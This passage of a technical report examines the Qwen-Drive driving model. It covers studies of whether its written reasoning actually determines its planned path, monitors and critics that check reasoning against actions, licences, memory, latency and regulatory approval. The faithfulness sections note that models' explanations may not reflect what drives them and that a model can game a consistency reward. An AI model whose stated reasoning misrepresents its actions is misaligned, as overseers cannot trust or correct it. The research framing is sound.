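| Paraphrase | Keeps the meaning | (the control) |
| Mistake | Rewrites the decision wrongly | "Nudge left" becomes "nudge right" |
| Negate | Reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |
| Swap | Inserts a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with a vehicle |
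| Filler | Replaces the text with meaningless tokens of the same length | A row of full stops |
| Delete | Removes the text | Nothing remains |

The paraphrase is essential, because a model may react to any change in wording. For each scene, the researchers measured how far an edit moved the path and subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

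They then compared the effect of the text's meaning with the effect of blanking the cameras. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a negation moves the path by 0.35 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.10 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the 0.25-metre difference. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 2.5 metres, the meaning of the text has a tenth of the effect of the images.

In all four models, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. This comparison makes the text's effect look a little small, because a model without images loses nearly all its information about the road. But if the planner followed the reasoning, negating a decision to stop should make the vehicle keep going, which would be a large change in the path.

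In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had named as its reason, such as a vehicle ahead, along with its shadow and reflections. They then had the model write its reasoning and plan a path again, to test whether the named object had influenced the planned path. From both experiments, they conclude that the models' reasoning is only weakly tied to their driving.

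None of the four models is Qwen-Drive, but the two Alpamayo models have planners of a similar design. The result makes it more likely, but does not prove, that Qwen-Drive's written reasoning has only a weak effect on its planned path. The reasoning does have some effect in Alpamayo-1.5, since the controller that adjusts its influence slightly raised the model's Waymo score.

### Driving without reasoning, or training the two to agree

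One response is to drop the written reasoning, as Rawal and colleagues did in NoRD, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026. In the Qwen team's table, NoRD has a Waymo test RFS of 7.71, compared with 7.56 for AutoVLA, which writes out its reasoning. Qwen-Drive's own SFT planner scores 7.76 with the text switched off. On these tests, a planner can evidently do well without written reasoning, and it would also respond sooner.

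Other teams want to keep the written reasoning and make it affect the planned path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reasoning and the action. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had only supervised training, so its weak coupling isn't evidence against that reward. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but its coupling was also weak.

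*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a learned critic called Pinocchio, which checks for contradictions between a model's observations, written reasoning and actions. Training against this critic made the reasoning more consistent and the driving more robust in unfamiliar scenarios. This would address the case where Qwen-Drive's text and path agree but neither accounts for the child, provided that the critic detects the child.

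However, a model can earn a reward for agreement between its text and its path by better describing a path it would have chosen anyway. The text would then predict the car's movements, which is enough for monitoring, but editing the text still wouldn't redirect the car.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the training labels instead. A rule-based planner produces each path, and software converts the planner's record of what decided it, such as constraints and safety checks, into the reasoning text. The text therefore gives the actual cause of the motion, whereas Qwen-Drive's training explanations only reconstruct one. However, the model learns from a rule-based planner, which may drive worse than people do. Even with accurate labels, the trained model may not use its own text when it plans.

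A car could also check whether the stated reasoning matches the planned path as it drives, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor for this. The comparison is difficult because the reasoning can refer to the layout of the street, as in "Turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right", while the path is a list of coordinates. The monitor has to work out what a right turn would look like at that junction before it can check whether the path makes one. It could detect when Qwen-Drive writes "stop" but plans to continue, but it couldn't determine which of the two was right.

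### The experiment that would settle it for Qwen-Drive

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that edits Qwen-Drive's reasoning. The model suits one well, because its normal solver makes no random choices after drawing the starting numbers. If the researcher keeps those numbers, the images, the past path and the command the same, any real change in the path must come from the text. The experiment could run as follows:

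1. Choose scenes with two safe options, such as waiting behind a stopped van or passing it before a distant cyclist arrives.
2. Let the VLM write its reasoning, reinsert the same text unchanged, and check that the path stays the same.
3. Replace the text with a paraphrase, the opposite decision, a sentence from another scene, filler of the same length, and nothing, and plan again each time.
4. Measure how far the path moves and whether it moves in the direction the new text calls for.
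5. Repeat this with the SFT and RL planners, to see whether reinforcement learning taught the planner to disregard the text.

The second step matters because reinserting even unchanged text can alter a robot's next action. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study that swaps object names in a robot's reasoning, the researchers reinserted the robot's own unchanged text at one point in a task. Its next action shifted by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. Without this check, they might have attributed such a shift to the meaning of an edit.

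The filler would help test the team's suspicion about extra internal information. If a row of full stops raised the scores as much as real reasoning does, the gain would come from the additional processing. A more direct test would compute the sentence's keys and values from a prompt without images, so that they contained information only from the words. But the planner wasn't trained on such inputs, so a poor result could be due to their unfamiliarity.

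A second set of scenes should have only one safe option. The researcher would insert a dangerous sentence into the reasoning, such as "continue, the road is clear" when a child is in front of the car, and this should not affect the planned path. The most useful planner would follow the text in the first set but not in the second, though its written reasoning would then be least reliable as an explanation when the danger is greatest.

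If changing "wait" to "pass" in the first set moved the path by several metres in the right direction, and a paraphrase hardly moved it, the sentence would be determining the path. If both edits moved the path by only a few centimetres, correcting the sentence would change the written explanation but have little effect on where the car goes.

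## Running the model, its licences and its use in a car

### The files and the memory they need

The full download is 13.8 GB. The VLM takes up 9.1 GB, the two planners 2.1 GB each and the perception head 0.5 GB, according to the Hugging Face model card.

The sample code loads the weights as bfloat16 numbers of two bytes each. At that size, the VLM has about 4.55 billion parameters and a planner about 1.05 billion, or 5.6 billion together. The team's figure of 5.0 billion is lower because it leaves out the token embeddings, a table that gives each token its initial list of numbers.

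No single task needs all the files:

| Task | Parts to load | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | VLM | 9.1 GB |
| 3D perception | VLM and perception head | 9.6 GB |
| Planning | VLM and one planner | 11.2 GB |
| All three | VLM, perception head and one planner | 11.7 GB |

The computer also has to hold the prompt's keys and values, which should take little memory because only eight of the VLM's layers store them for every token. If each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, the roughly 4,300 image tokens of a planning prompt need about 0.14 GB. Other intermediate results need more, but a graphics card with 16 GB of memory should be enough for planning. Loading the weights as four-byte numbers would double their size from 11.2 GB to 22.4 GB.

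### Three ways to run it

On its own, the VLM answers questions about pictures in the same way as Qwen3.5-4B. With the perception head attached, it produces 3D boxes, an occupancy grid and a road map. With a planner, it produces paths, either directly or after writing its reasoning.

The SFT planner works with or without reasoning, but on the model card the team advises running the RL planner only with reasoning. In Stage 4, the team scored only paths that the planner generated with a reasoning text, so it never optimised the planner to work without one.

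The planner with the better NAVSIM score is also slower, because the VLM has to generate a sentence, one token at a time, before the planner can start. The SFT planner can skip this step and loses only 0.4 points on NAVSIM.

### What the team released and what others would have to rebuild

The team released weights, code and demo data under Apache 2.0. These are enough to use the model, test it or train it further, but not to repeat its training.

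The model card describes the software in the repository as "inference code", meaning code for running a finished model, and doesn't mention training code. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes much of the training method, including the loss functions, rewards and data mixture. An experienced team could write its own training code from this, but small choices that the paper leaves out could change the results.

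The training data are harder to replace. On 9 September 2026, the Hugging Face page for *Qwen-Drive-1.0* had no linked dataset. The original drives are public, so another team could rebuild most of the planning samples, but it would have to generate its own versions of the 3.09 million rewritten answers and the planning explanations. The 30,000 examples from Chinese roads come from the Qwen-Drive team's own recordings.

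### The licences of the training data

Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, but a developer can only grant rights that it has. The datasets used to train Qwen-Drive have their own terms, and some of those terms also apply to models trained on the data.

Waymo (2025) has the strictest terms that apply here. Its agreement covers any model, including its weights, trained "in whole or in part" on the Waymo Open Dataset. It allows research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experiments. It forbids commercial use and using the model in a system whose main purpose is to serve customers, even for free.

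The agreement also bans using such a model to operate a vehicle or help operate one, and this clause has no exception for research. Read literally, it would stop a university from trying the model in its own test car.

A developer may publish weights trained on Waymo's data, but must include a copy of Waymo's licence agreement and a prominent notice that its non-commercial terms also bind later users. The copy of Qwen-Drive's model card consulted for this report has no such notice. The notice could be elsewhere in the release, or Alibaba could have a separate commercial licence, which Waymo invites developers to ask about.

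If someone uses such a model commercially, the rights to it become void, and anyone who received it under those rights has to delete it. Everyone who accepts the agreement also promises not to enforce against Waymo any intellectual property rights in what they built from the data, which could be a drawback for a carmaker that competes with Waymo.

The robotaxi developer Motional owns nuScenes and nuPlan, and NAVSIM and OpenScene are built from nuPlan. Motional (2026) offers its datasets free for academic use under non-commercial terms and sells licences for commercial use. Motional (2021) describes the same arrangement for nuPlan.

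Autonomous Vision's *nuPlan*, a guide for researchers, lists the dataset's licence as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, along with nuPlan's own terms of use. The ShareAlike ("SA") condition requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. If it does, the team would need separate permission to offer the model under Apache 2.0.

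NVIDIA's terms for PAI-AV seem more favourable to companies. Users must accept NVIDIA's dataset agreement before downloading the data. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car platforms have open licensing that allows commercial use* describes the company's driving datasets as licensed for commercial and non-commercial applications, for organisations that develop internally with NVIDIA technology. The requirement to use NVIDIA technology could be a problem for a carmaker that uses another company's chips.

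The table shows how much each owner's data contributed.

| Owner | Samples for the planner | Frames with 3D labels | Commercial use under the free terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional | 890,000 (31%) | 635,000 (all) | No |
| Waymo | 557,000 (20%) | None | No |
| NVIDIA | 1,380,000 (49%) | None | Yes, with conditions |

About half of the planner's samples and all of the 3D labels therefore come from datasets whose free terms exclude commercial use. The VLM's text training also used pictures from all three owners, through datasets such as nuScenes-QA, NuPlanQA and WaymoQA. Every mode uses the VLM, so leaving out an added module would not avoid the problem.

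It is unclear whether these terms bind a carmaker that never downloaded the datasets and received only the weights, under Apache 2.0. The answer may depend on the country and on whether the carmaker knew of the terms. A cautious company could ask Waymo and Motional for commercial licences, or train a new planner from the original Qwen3.5-4B on its own driving data.

Going back to the original VLM would probably lower planning quality only slightly, since the team's planner scored almost as well with it on Waymo's ratings. But the company would lose the 3D perception and the better answers about traffic, and it would need enough recorded driving of its own.

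### The licence of NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA has made its competing models simpler to use commercially. It licenses the weights of *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) under OpenMDW-1.1, the Linux Foundation's permissive licence for open AI models, and the code under Apache 2.0. It describes the model as "ready for commercial use". In its announcement of the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA says the OpenMDW licence covers fine-tuning, derivative models and commercial redistribution. ChannelLife reports that this licence now applies to the whole Alpamayo family.

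Apache 2.0 nominally gives a carmaker similar freedom with Qwen-Drive. But NVIDIA explicitly offers its weights for commercial products, while Qwen-Drive's model card contains no such offer, and the model depends on data from two companies that restrict commercial use.

NVIDIA's release also includes more resources for adapting a model, including training recipes, a pipeline that labels data automatically, and AlpaGym, a tool for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* reports more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo models by August 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use in cars, because a download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for a carmaker's.

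Qwen-Drive's small size is an advantage. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA expects developers to adapt it in the cloud and then distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) before putting the smaller model in a car. Qwen-Drive is already about the size of such a distilled model.

### One model for the cockpit and the driving

Carmakers have typically used one computer for driving and another for the cockpit's screens and voice assistant. The Qwen team argues for a single model on the grounds that carmakers are combining these computers, which saves on hardware and integration but leaves less computing power for each function.

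Planning with Qwen-Drive needs 11.2 GB for weights. Adding a separate cockpit model of the same size as the VLM would raise this to 20.3 GB, so sharing one VLM between planning and the cockpit would save about 9.1 GB.

The saving in computation is smaller, because each task gives the VLM different input, which it has to process separately. Planning uses twelve pictures from three cameras, perception uses six or eight pictures from a single moment, and a passenger's question may involve a photo of a restaurant menu. The team lists the differences in input format, timing and resolution as a limitation, but its concern is that they may limit how much the tasks learn from one another.

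Safety engineers have a more basic objection to combining the two functions, which is that a fault in one could cause a dangerous failure in the other. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls the principle of preventing this "freedom from interference". An entertainment system can freeze without hurting anyone, so carmakers develop it to lower safety standards than the brakes. If the entertainment system shares a processor with the planner, a passenger's long question could delay the planner's next path when the car needs to avoid a cyclist.

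Engineers can deal with much of this by reserving processor time and memory for driving and letting the cockpit use only what is left. Both functions could read the same stored copy of the weights, as long as neither can change it and each has its own working memory.

The assistant and the planner are harder to update separately because they share a VLM. If the carmaker trains the VLM further to improve the assistant's Portuguese, the new weights could change how the car drives, because the Planning Expert learned to use the old VLM's keys and values. The carmaker would have to test the planner again and perhaps retrain it. With two copies of the VLM, it could update the assistant without affecting the planner, but it would lose the memory saving that was the reason for sharing.

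The team's argument also depends on a VLM working well as an assistant while the car is moving, but the team reports no trial in which the model assisted a passenger while planning a path.

### How quickly it would respond

The results in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* don't include a response time. If the model took half a second to compute a path, a car travelling at 50 km/h would be about 7 metres past the path's starting point by the time the path was ready.

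The time needed to write out the reasoning could be a problem in a car. As a rough estimate, the computer has to read about 8 GB from memory, most of the VLM's weights, to write each token. If a car's computer can read 250 GB per second, each token takes at least 32 milliseconds, and a 15-token sentence takes about half a second. Processing the pictures and running the planner's ten steps would add to the delay. Engineers could reduce it by storing the weights with less precision or using faster memory, but they would have to check that the model still planned equally well.

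For comparison, *Alpamayo-R1* reports a response time of 99 milliseconds and successful road tests in city traffic. This shows that a model that writes its reasoning and then generates a path by flow matching can run fast enough to drive a real car. It doesn't show that Alpamayo would be faster than Qwen-Drive on the same computer, because response time depends on the hardware and the length of the reasoning.

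### What the tests leave out

The team reports no tests on a real car or with failing sensors. The planner uses three forward-facing cameras and no radar or laser scanner. Mud on the front camera could hide a cyclist completely, and the planner would still output 50 waypoints because its output has no way to indicate a blocked view. A carmaker would have to add a separate system that detects the blocked camera and stops the car safely.

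The results also come from little driving. In AlpaSim, the only closed-loop test, the RL planner drove about 88 km (55 miles), assuming the 916 scenarios average 200 metres.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its robotaxis drove without a driver on real roads up to June 2026, as Fortune reported. Waymo found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers a complete service in chosen cities, with sensors and backup systems that Qwen-Drive doesn't have. But injury crashes are so rare that it takes a very large distance to show whether a car has fewer of them than people do, and even a dangerous driver would probably not injure anyone in 55 miles.

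### Approval in China

Regulators approve vehicles for particular conditions, so a carmaker couldn't get approval for Qwen-Drive's weights alone. In November 2023, four Chinese ministries started a pilot programme for cars that drive themselves under set conditions. A carmaker in the programme must put its vehicle through tests and a safety assessment before using the automated functions on designated roads.

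In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited situations, but a person must take over when prompted. Both approvals were for specific roads and limited speeds. A carmaker that wanted to use Qwen-Drive in a Level 3 car would have to show that the whole vehicle was safe, including the controller that follows the planned path and the system that takes over when a camera fails.
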